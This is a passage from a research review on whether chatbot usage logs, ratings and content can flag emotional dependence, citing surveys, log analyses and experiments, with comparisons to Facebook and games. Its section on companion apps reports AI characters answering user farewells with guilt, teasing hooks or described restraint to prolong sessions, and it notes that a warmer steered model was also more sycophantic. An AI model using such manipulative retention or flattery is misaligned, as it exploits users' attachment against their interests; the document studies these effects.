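This study, which covered adult Character.AI users in general rather than students, also found that 92.9% of people showed companionship in their logs, while 11.8% said they sought it. The 11.8% chose companionship as their single main reason for using chatbots, whereas the 92.9% had at least one companionship conversation among those they donated, which averaged about 20 per person. Someone who mostly plays adventure games but donated one heart-to-heart talk would count only toward the 92.9%, even if they reported their main reason accurately.

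Relying on volunteers weakens such studies. In the supplement's regression table, more intense users were less likely to donate their chats, although a sentence beneath the table states the opposite. People with lower well-being were more likely to donate. The researchers adjusted for differences between donors and others, but the people with the most informative logs may be the least willing to share them.

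### Does intensity come before the trouble?

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year, starting with 1,182 people and ending with 439. People who used chatbots intensely at the start tended to do so a year later (a standardized coefficient of 0.43). They also went on to use them more for companionship and to confide in them more. But early intensity had no detectable direct association with later well-being (−0.03) once the model accounted for earlier well-being and later intensity.

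Early intensity was also indirectly associated with later well-being. It predicted later intensity, which went with lower well-being, and the product of the two steps was also −0.03, but statistically significant. The researchers see this as support for the idea that sustained engagement matters. It offers little for early warning, because later intensity and later well-being come from the same survey, and either could have changed first. A company trying to predict a user's well-being a year ahead would have only the early measurement. Adding the direct and indirect paths gives an association of about −0.06, which is far too weak to pick out individuals.

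The researchers also replaced later intensity with various blends of the early and late measurements. The association with well-being weakened as the blends gave more weight to the early measurement. With a good leading indicator, the association should weaken less. On this evidence, intensity is more like a coincident indicator, which changes at about the same time as the thing it tracks.

Still, the follow-up does not rule out that intense use could give early warning of harm. Everyone in it had already used Character.AI for more than a month, and about half for more than a year, so any harm from the first weeks would already be reflected in the earlier well-being that the model controls for. Two surveys a year apart would also miss a crisis that began and ended between them. Many participants could not be reached because they had left the recruitment site, and the more intense users were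 again less likely to return. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the missing people, but no correction can show what happened to them. Intensity was also self-reported, and a detailed log might detect warning signs better.

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults. They did so four times in a year, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling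 less connected.

Both could be true, and Dunn interprets the results as a possible cycle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier. If so, rising use would be an early sign for some people and a late one for others, and a usage log would not show which. The result also depends on the questionnaire. A single question may pick up a temporary low mood that a broader scale smooths out, or it may be noisier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

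### Ratings and warning signs in Claude conversations

The Claude study, *Who's in Charge?*, graded the conversations themselves. Besides the rated exchanges, it covers 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small language model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential distortion and for four conditions that might make distortion more likely, including attachment and reliance. On this scale, a user who can't get through the day without the chatbot shows severe reliance.

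Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Conversations with more severe attachment and reliance generally had more potential for distortion, and a larger share of them showed signs that the user had actually been misled or had acted against their own values. This supports using signs of dependence as a warning. However, the same model graded everything from the same transcript, so a general impression that the user was doing badly could have raised all the grades.

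The check on the model's grading was also lenient. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. A model that graded every conversation "mild" would pass that test for all but the severe ones.

Users gave worrying exchanges more thumbs-up than usual, so approval largely fails as a signal of harm. A company couldn't simply treat praise as a warning either, since most of it presumably goes to ordinary help. Ratings dropped among users who had acted against their own values, but that drop comes too late to serve as an early warning. According to the study, people who regret following a chatbot's advice may also never come back to say so.

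Rated conversations are also a doubtful basis for tracking trends. The share of them with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but there are several possible reasons. The chatbot may have become more harmful, users may have come to trust it more, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings.

### How rarity defeats a simple alarm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The company is concerned about patterns such as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

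A base rate of 0.15% means 1,500 cases among a million users. If 60% of them are in the top tenth by time spent, a company that flags that whole tenth would find 900 cases among 100,000 people. The flag's positive predictive value would be 0.9%, six times the base rate, but about 99 of every 100 flagged users would be false positives. Learning more about heavy users wouldn't make the flag much more accurate, because even if all 1,500 cases were in the top tenth, its positive predictive value would be only 1.5%.

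The table compares this with other rules. The shares found and the false-alarm rates are assumptions for illustration.

| Rule, applied to a million users | Attached users found | Others flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth by time, containing 60% of cases | 900 | 99,100 | 0.9% |
| Top hundredth by time, containing 20% of cases | 300 | 9,700 | 3% |
| Content detector: finds 60%, wrongly flags 1% of others | 900 | 9,985 | 8% |
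| Content detector: finds 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 900 | 999 | 47% |

For half of its flags to be correct, a detector that finds 60% of cases must wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 unaffected users. Showing that a detector meets this standard is hard. If reviewers checked 3,000 unaffected users and found no false alarms, they could be 95% confident only that the true false-alarm rate was below about 0.1%. The comparison with 400 survey respondents is far too small. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges the problem of detecting rare cases and compares it to testing for a disease so rare that even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

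The 0.15% estimate could have the same problem. If the detector behind it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unaffected users, and nobody corrected for this, about two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. The figures also describe possible signs during one week, so they don't estimate how many people are dependent.

Time spent with a chatbot is a weak warning sign, but it can still help a company decide which users to survey. If everyone replied honestly, a company would have to survey about 67,000 randomly chosen users to reach 100 with heightened attachment. If it surveyed only the tenth of users who spend the most time with the chatbot, about 11,000 would be enough.

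### Would trends, night use or content do better?

Comparing people with their own past is better than comparing them with everyone else. An alarm that looks for change would not flag a novelist who always writes with a chatbot for three hours a night, but it would flag someone whose use has doubled since last month. Phang and colleagues tried something similar with emotional cues. For each power user with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. The trend was flat or downward for most of these users and upward for a small group.

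The researchers had too little information about the lives of people with rising trend lines to know whether they were becoming dependent. Some of the downward trends may be an artefact of selection, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use and more ordinary days would tend to follow. Chance is a bigger problem for an alarm based on these trends. If a company applied the usual 5% significance test to a million users whose habits hadn't changed, about 25,000 would show a "significant" rise, many times the 1,500 users it hopes to find.

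Night use might be a useful warning sign because lost sleep harms the rest of a person's life, and logs record the time of every message. But OpenAI's analysis grouped conversations by day, and users in the Character.AI surveys reported only their average daily time, so neither tested whether night use signals dependence. A rule based on the clock would also flag night-shift workers and parents of newborns. Flagging only people who chat later than they used to might avoid some of these errors, though a new job or a new baby would still cause them.

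Message content has the best evidence so far. It matched what ChatGPT users said about friendship, and in the donated Character.AI chats it was more closely related to well-being than intensity was. Even the topic of a conversation can help a detector, because base rates differ by topic. In the Claude study, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

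A single message from an attached user will often show no sign of attachment. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment. If attached users send as many messages as other users, about one in five of their messages would show these signs. If they send five times as many, only one in 25 would. OpenAI says signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages, but its work on recognizing risks that emerge over time has so far focused on self-harm and harm to others.

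Combining content with time looks like the most promising approach. Suppose the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate had to flag a person in two separate weeks before that person counted as attached. If its errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 9,985 to about 100. It would still find 540 of the 1,500 attached users, and its positive predictive value would be about 84%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a novelist who is flagged for writing a despairing character will be writing the same character next week. Requiring a second flag removes random errors but doesn't help people the detector misclassifies for the same reason every week, whereas asking the user a brief question might.

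### What the logs leave out

Even a detailed usage log can't show what caused a pattern. If someone's conversations become more emotional over three months, the chatbot may have encouraged it, or the person may be going through a divorce and using the chatbot to talk about it. Phang and colleagues say they could not separate these explanations with platform data, which is one reason they also ran an experiment.

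Logs also stop tracking people when they leave a service. In the Character.AI follow-up, 108 of the 439 returning participants had stopped using the service, and the researchers could score their later use as zero only because those people answered a survey. From its logs alone, a company can't tell whether a former user has recovered or now uses a rival chatbot all night. Less intense users in the follow-up were also more likely to stop, so average intensity among a service's remaining users could rise even if none of them had changed their habits.

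The largest gap between logs and self-reports concerns life outside the app. In the same follow-up, more intense users reported spending less time with other people in person, and those who spent more time with others reported higher well-being. Reduced contact accounts for perhaps a quarter of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. The path through in-person contact was about −0.02, compared with a remaining direct association of −0.06 that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link, which is a stronger claim than their coefficients support. They measured contact with one question, in the same survey as well-being, and can't tell whether chatting replaced time with friends or filled time users already spent alone.

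Usage logs may not show whether someone cancelled dinner to keep chatting or chatted because a friend cancelled dinner. To find out, a company has to ask its users, as Facebook did when it linked survey answers to usage logs, and then work out how the people who answered differ from those who did not.

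## Experiments that changed how people used AI

Researchers can test whether a chatbot makes people lonely by randomly assigning the suspected cause, which logs and surveys alone can't establish. Four recent experiments each treated time spent with AI differently. In one, participants decided how long to chat. In another, researchers fixed the schedule and varied the chatbot's personality. In a third, they took AI away for two weeks, and in the fourth, they tried to keep people talking after they had said goodbye.

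### When people choose their own hours

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports a 28-day trial. The trial was the experimental half of a project by OpenAI and MIT, and Phang and colleagues analysed ChatGPT logs for the other half. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. These assignments changed how participants and the chatbot talked, but had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

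That doesn't prove voice and topic are harmless. With about 327 people using each mode, a simple comparison of two modes would often miss a difference smaller than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). Adjusting for starting scores makes the test more sensitive, but it could still miss small effects.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their group, ended up more dependent and less social than lighter users. But they weren't assigned to use it longer, so this comparison has the same weakness as the usage logs. A breakup in the second week, for example, could lead someone both to chat more and to see fewer friends.

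Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), make this objection with an imaginary participant named Jonny. He starts with the maximum loneliness score of 32, uses the chatbot heavily and ends at 22. They argue that the analysis would link his heavy use to a high final score even though he had improved. This part of their critique is mistaken, because the analysis adjusts for starting scores. In effect, it compares Jonny with other people who started at 32, and if they ended at 30, his 22 would count in the chatbot's favor. Suppose the regression is

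final score = *a* + *b* × starting score + *c* × daily time

Subtracting the starting score from both sides gives

change in score = *a* + (*b* − 1) × starting score + *c* × daily time

The coefficient for time, *c*, is the same in both.

Their broader objection still holds, because adjusting for starting scores cannot account for later events, such as a breakup in week two. Starting scores are also imprecise. Suppose 80% of the variation in a questionnaire's scores is real and the rest is noise, and that starting scores correlate with later use at 0.09, the size of the correlation for social contact in this trial. Even if use had no effect and nobody's true condition changed, the regression would show a coefficient of about 0.02. That is small, but so are all the trial's effects, according to Ophir and colleagues.

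Ophir and colleagues also doubt that participants' chatbot use, which averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, could do much harm. They suggest the study's main message should be that participants became less lonely on average, especially with the engaging voice. But the abstract of the revised paper reports no significant effect of voice. The average improvement also isn't evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness, because everyone in the trial used one. Ophir and colleagues accept that a month of light use can't show that chatbots are safe, and call for experiments that assign how long people use a chatbot.

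Time spent chatting can be a warning sign of harm without causing it. If lonely people simply chat longer, chat time could still help a company find them, although asking them to chat less might not help. The trial is weak evidence even for this use, because it compared time over the whole month with questionnaires at the end, so it can't show that use rose before people's lives got worse.

### A warmer chatbot on a fixed timetable

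In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled how much people talked to a chatbot and varied how strongly it sought a relationship with them. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internals researchers can alter. The model represents text as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a "steering vector", a pattern they could add to these numbers to make the model warmer or subtract to make it colder. A warmer version joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have lived experiences. Participants could not easily undo the change by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

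The chatbot had five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and returned about a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics, and gave some a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

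After the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between warm and cold versions at any stage.

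A company that chose between these chatbots after one conversation would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm one later. It would also have trouble noticing the decline, which was about three points in a month. Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderately warm setting of +0.5, so a company that chose the most engaging version would also be choosing the one people became most attached to. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28.

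Meanwhile, people became sadder about parting from the chatbot. Each week they rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The ratings rose by an average of 1.92 points per week, and faster with warmer versions. But their sense that the chatbot understood them declined, which one would not expect in a deepening friendship.

Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Dependence may become visible only when access is about to end, but the question also meant something different that week, because someone may be sad to finish a month-long project without having been sad on earlier Fridays. The researchers therefore added a behavioral test that let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot after everything else was done. About 44% did so, and they reported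 much more sadness than those who left at once (65.6 points versus 35.9). However, many users of the coldest version also said goodbye, so saying goodbye isn't a simple measure of attachment.

Kirk and colleagues compared wanting, measured by sadness at parting, with liking, measured by ratings after each session. They sorted people by whether each measure rose or fell over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
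|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting did not rise** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signs that dependency was forming in the 23.0% of participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This doesn't show that chatbots made 23% of people dependent. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 41.1%, so 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. Fewer did because wanting and liking tended to move together. The 23.0% also includes people who used the cold versions, and it counts a small rise in sadness the same as a large one.

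The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The reported number needed to harm was 23, meaning that one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with warm chatbots showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with cold ones. So most people who showed it with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. When people also discussed emotional topics, the number needed to harm was 11, or about nine extra cases per hundred people.

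The steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, so flattery could explain some of the difference in attachment.

Warm chatbots made people feel slightly better right after a conversation, but a month of use brought no detectable psychosocial benefit. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), and the effect on social health was 0.04 and not significant. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the political conversations may have helped people, rather than the emotional ones directly harming them, because people who discussed emotions did about as well as those who had only one session.

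The researchers scheduled and paid for every session in the trial and allowed people to miss only one a week, so they didn't measure whether anyone would have returned voluntarily or stayed for hours. A log of visits would therefore look almost the same for a person in the 23.0% as for anyone else. People with warm versions rated themselves more likely to seek AI companionship in the future, by 5.83 points out of 100, but this measures intention rather than actual use.

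### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. They randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI addresses and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. Other researchers had already used this design, called a deactivation experiment, to study social media.

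Stopping for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. People in the two-week group also had more in-person contact and felt more supported, but their emotional state and general well-being did not detectably improve. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey.

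About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42.3% of responses described little or no change, but 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Someone who asks an aunt for a recipe, for example, might also hear about her holiday. If AI increases loneliness by replacing such exchanges, a classifier that looks for emotional conversations will miss much of the effect, because a request for a recipe contains no sign of distress.

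The researchers then tested whether heavier users gained more by stopping. Self-reported daily time made no difference (coefficient 0.002), but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had larger reductions in loneliness (−0.109). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become a bigger part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their day. Account age was not randomly assigned, however, and long-standing users may also differ in other ways, such as age or occupation.

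Account age would be a poor warning sign of unhealthy dependence. A company knows it exactly, but it increases at the same rate for everyone who keeps an account, whether their use is harmless or compulsive.

The result for daily time is also weaker than it looks. People estimate their own screen time imprecisely, and such errors hide real relationships. The trial had also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, which left less variation to analyse. The published *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 in either direction for account age. If the estimate for daily time was equally precise, the data would be compatible with heavier users gaining almost twice as much as average users, or almost nothing.

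Unequal dropout is a problem for the main finding. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The bonus for complying may explain this, because it was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. If some people in the one-day group dropped out because their social lives were improving and they were too busy to finish, those who remained would be unusually lonely, and two weeks without AI would look more helpful than it was.

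The additional finishers make up about 13.5% of those who completed the two-week condition. In the worst case, if they were the people whose loneliness fell most, removing them would shift the group's average change in loneliness by about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual changes. If early and late loneliness scores correlate at 0.8, that equals about 0.16 standard deviations of loneliness itself, which is more than the whole effect. Dropout is unlikely to be that selective, and the researchers got similar results when they gave more weight to participants resembling those who had left, but the effect is small enough that dropout could still account for some or all of it.

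Participants also knew which group they were in. This may have affected their self-reported loneliness and contact with others, since people who have given up ChatGPT for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the other group. The ChatGPT data that some participants shared were consistent with this, but too imprecise to confirm it.

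The study recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would tend to exclude anyone who felt unable to stop. So it is better evidence about how everyday AI use affects ordinary users than about dependence.

### Staying after saying goodbye

An app's replies can also make it difficult to stop for a single evening. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of six apps in which GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Flourish, a wellness app, never responded manipulatively. The other five did so in 37.4% of 1,000 farewells, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, others hinted at something the user would miss, and a few described physically restraining the user.

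The audit doesn't establish that anyone designed these replies to retain users. The researchers chose popular characters at random on some of the apps, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend might respond this way to any farewell. But the replies appeared after only four exchanges, so users can encounter them without a long relationship with a character.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read either one of the manipulative replies or a slightly different neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

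| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
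| Says it needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it stayed about six times as long after saying goodbye as those who received a neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times is closer to the increase in messages. The extra 82 seconds lengthened the whole conversation by about 9%, which a product team could easily mistake for an improvement.

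When De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test of the teasing reply with 1,160 people, those who received it were more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye (about 68 points out of 100, against 51). The two groups gave similar ratings for how much they expected to enjoy continuing (about 57), so enjoyment did not explain the longer stays. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after manipulative replies. Some of these messages were complaints, such as one participant's "Are you threatening me?"

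But curiosity, as the researchers measured it, accounts for only six or seven extra seconds in their statistical model. Many people may have stayed because it seems rude to leave someone who has just asked for a moment. Among 250 conversations that people continued after a manipulative reply, the researchers judged 42.8% of people's responses polite, and 75.4% of the people repeated that they wanted to leave.

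The last column of the table helps show whether unhappy users will leave. Intention to quit rose sharply after the needy and coercive replies, so a company that watched for departures might eventually drop them. The teasing reply kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit, although they recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company would therefore learn more by asking users about manipulation than by waiting for cancellations.

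Companies can also count the minutes users stay after saying goodbye. A message such as "I'm heading off now" marks the point at which the user has had enough, which is where the harmful part of a session begins in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The measure would miss most sessions, because only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three collections contained a farewell. But farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest ones. The measure would be especially useful in an A/B test of different replies, because every group will include some people who linger out of politeness.

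None of these experiments shows that manipulative farewells cause dependence. Participants were paid to talk to a chatbot that wasn't their own, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone wanted to return the next day.

### Do more hours mean more harm?

In these experiments, staying with an AI was separate from enjoying it. De Freitas and colleagues got people to stay longer without increasing their expected enjoyment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew sadder about leaving warm chatbots, though they found them less engaging.

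Fang and colleagues found that people who used a chatbot for longer ended up worse off, but Zhao and colleagues found that people who reported using ChatGPT for longer gained no more from giving it up. Both findings could be true if lonely people use AI more but everyone's loneliness falls equally when they stop. Time spent would then indicate who is lonely, but not who has become lonelier because of AI. The studies also covered different people. Fang and colleagues gave everyone a chatbot for a month, and participants used it for about five minutes a day on average, while Zhao and colleagues recruited established users who spent at least 15 minutes a day.

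Another possibility is that harm depends more on how often people turn to AI than on how many minutes they spend with it. Someone who asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague misses a conversation, whether the answer takes one minute or ten to read. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, offers some support for this. It suggests that frequency of use and changes in use over time may indicate dependence better than session length does. Dependent participants more often said their use had "increased a lot", while others said it had "increased a little". But these answers are self-reported and come from a single survey, and none of the four experiments tested how well frequency predicts harm.

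Continued use is easier to predict than harm. In the year-long follow-up of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that each additional unit of early intensity nearly doubled the odds that a person was still using chatbots (odds ratio 1.95). For someone with the average chance of continuing, about 75%, one more unit would raise that chance to about 85%. A company could use this to forecast subscriptions, but it couldn't identify dependence from continued use alone, because people who enjoy a service and people who can't give it up both tend to stay.

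Comparing warm chatbots with cold ones also can't settle the conflict over hours of use. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in social health between users of the two, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that people were less lonely when they stopped using AI altogether. If AI increases loneliness mainly by taking the place of other people, a cold assistant could increase it as much as a warm one.

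A direct test would randomly assign established users to different amounts of AI use, record how much they actually used it, and survey them before, during and after the change. If halving people's use had half the effect of stopping, it would reduce loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 6,300 people in each group without adjusting for starting loneliness scores. A university would find that expensive, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could run it as a small A/B test if it also asked them how lonely they were.

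## What logged use predicted on social media and in games

Facebook and several game publishers have linked usage logs to survey answers from tens of thousands of people. Their products differ from chatbots, but these are the largest tests so far of whether usage logs can show which users are struggling. In non-experimental studies, chatbot researchers have matched conversations with survey answers for only a few hundred people at a time.

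### How badly people estimate their own use

Most research on screen time has relied on people's own estimates of how much they use their phones or social media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 106 results from 47 studies that compared such estimates with logs. Self-reported and logged use correlated at 0.38, so the estimates accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. In three of 49 comparisons, the average estimate came within 5% of the logged average. The other 46 split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, so researchers can't correct old surveys by subtracting a standard amount.

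If the errors are random, older studies will have understated any link between use and well-being. If logged time and well-being correlate at −0.20, for example, a survey would show a correlation of about 0.38 × −0.20 = −0.08, and researchers would need roughly seven times as many participants to detect this weaker correlation.

But the errors in people's estimates may not be random. Parry and colleagues cite research finding that people's accuracy depended on how much they used media and on their well-being. One of the researchers writes in Flux that distressed people seem to be even worse than others at estimating their use. If unhappy people tend to overestimate, a survey will link screen time to unhappiness even where logs would show no connection. A correlation from an older survey could therefore be too small, too large or entirely false.

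Questionnaires about problematic use matched the logs even less well, with a correlation of 0.25. The weak match doesn't necessarily mean the questionnaires are flawed, since they cover lost control and damage as well as time, but it makes logs a poor substitute for them. If both measures follow bell curves, only about 19% of people in the top tenth for problematic use would also be in the top tenth for logged use, compared with 10% by chance.

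### Facebook's study of problematic use

In May 2018, Facebook surveyed 20,505 American users and linked their answers to server logs for the previous four weeks. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019) classed use as problematic if people reported both serious harm and trouble with control. Serious harm meant that Facebook badly hurt their relationships, work or schoolwork, often made them lose sleep, or had a very negative effect on their lives. Trouble with control meant that they had very little or no control over their time on Facebook, or were very concerned about missing posts.

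By this definition, 3.1% of American users had a problem. The researchers call that an upper bound because stricter definitions require harm in several areas of life. But a looser definition would give a higher figure, and the survey missed people who had already quit Facebook. Facebook later adopted a deliberately wider definition. Meta's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021) acknowledges that this would produce a higher percentage, and that questions that presume a problem could raise it further. A company has to decide what counts as a problem before it can calculate a warning sign's positive predictive value.

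Cheng and colleagues compared problematic users with others of similar age, gender, number of friends and time since joining. The table's last column gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations.

| Logged behavior over four weeks | Problematic users compared with others | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 21.6% more | 0.28 |
| Different hours of the day with a visit | More | 0.24 |
| Seeing posts or comments about phone or social media addiction | 2.1 times as likely | 0.22 |
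| Messages sent | 62.7% more | 0.20 |
| Share of notifications responded to | Higher | 0.18 |
| Share of time spent in the News Feed | 7.7% lower | 0.18 |
| Number of sessions | 13.5% more | 0.16 |
| Share of sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. | Higher | 0.16 |
| Deactivating the account and coming back | 2.6 times as likely | 0.16 |

Total time shows the largest gap between problematic users and others, but the gap is still small, at 0.28 standard deviations. If time spent follows a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen problematic user would have a 58% chance of having spent more time on Facebook than a randomly chosen other user. A cut-off that flagged 10% of the other users would catch only about 16% of the problematic ones. If 3.1% of all users are problematic, about 5% of the users flagged would be problematic.

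Combining signals would not help much. The researchers didn't publish a predictive model, but the table allows an optimistic estimate. This estimate leaves out the counts of sessions and hours, which largely repeat total time, and assumes that the other seven signals are unrelated to one another. Together, those seven would separate the groups by about 0.53 standard deviations, and the positive predictive value at the same cut-off would be about 7%.

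Deactivation alone identifies problematic users about as well. If they are 2.6 times as likely as other users to deactivate and return, then about 8% of the people who deactivate and return are problematic users. Some people who return may have tried to stop and failed, but people also deactivate to concentrate before an exam, and problematic and other users gave Facebook similar reasons for leaving.

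Problematic users spent a smaller share of their time in the News Feed than other users, a larger share looking at profiles, and no larger share on videos. They also sent 39% more messages per hour. This pattern doesn't fit the stereotype of someone scrolling for hours. Ranking people by time spent could even point to the wrong groups, because the women in the sample spent 16% more time on Facebook than the men, yet men were 1.4 times as likely to report problematic use.

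A measure of user sentiment would also have been misleading, because problematic users rated their time on Facebook as 9.1% *more* valuable than others did. Cheng and colleagues considered whether these users were justifying their habit to themselves, but doubt it because the same users did not rate their interactions on the site as more meaningful. Perhaps people come to depend on a product partly because it gives them something they value.

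The researchers surveyed people only once, so the study doesn't show whether any of these signals appears early. People who had recently had a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use. A breakup could lead someone to message friends late at night and feel worse about everything, including Facebook, or heavy use could have contributed to the breakup.

### Hours of play and well-being

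Studies of games have tested timing more directly. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski at the Oxford Internet Institute began with play records that Electronic Arts supplied for *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* and Nintendo of America supplied for *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*. In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (2021), they report that people who played more felt slightly better. Regardless of hours played, well-being was also related to players' motivations and to how well a game met their psychological needs.

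Happier people may have had more time to play, so a larger study followed players over time. Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022), in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, combined six weeks of play records from seven publishers with three surveys of 38,935 players. They found little or no evidence that play time affected well-being in either direction. Players' motivation again seemed to matter more than how long they played.

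*Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the objection that six weeks is too short for harm to build up. It compared well-being with play over periods ranging from an hour to a year, using more than 140,000 hours of play by 703 American adults across 150 Nintendo Switch games. Hours played didn't predict well-being over any of these periods. The tests could not rule out a small effect, but the researchers think play is unlikely to have a meaningful effect that lasts more than two hours.

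Players' own judgement of how valuable their gaming time was did predict well-being. A company can't get that judgement from logs, but it could ask players. It would need to be careful about treating their answers as a warning sign, because Facebook users with problems rated the product more highly.

A more serious objection is that someone who plays all night and ignores email is unlikely to answer three surveys. Ballou and colleagues describe their participants as casual players. Even if heavy players do take part, they may be too few to affect the average. If heavy play lowered well-being by half a standard deviation in 2% of players and did nothing to the rest, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations. Chance alone typically produces a difference of that size in a simple comparison of two halves of a sample of 38,935. The game studies are good evidence that hours of play are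 harmless for most people who answer surveys, but they provide little evidence about whether a small group is in trouble.

### How much use people would rather avoid

Researchers can also measure loss of control by giving people a way to limit their own use. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) review their 2020 experiment, in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

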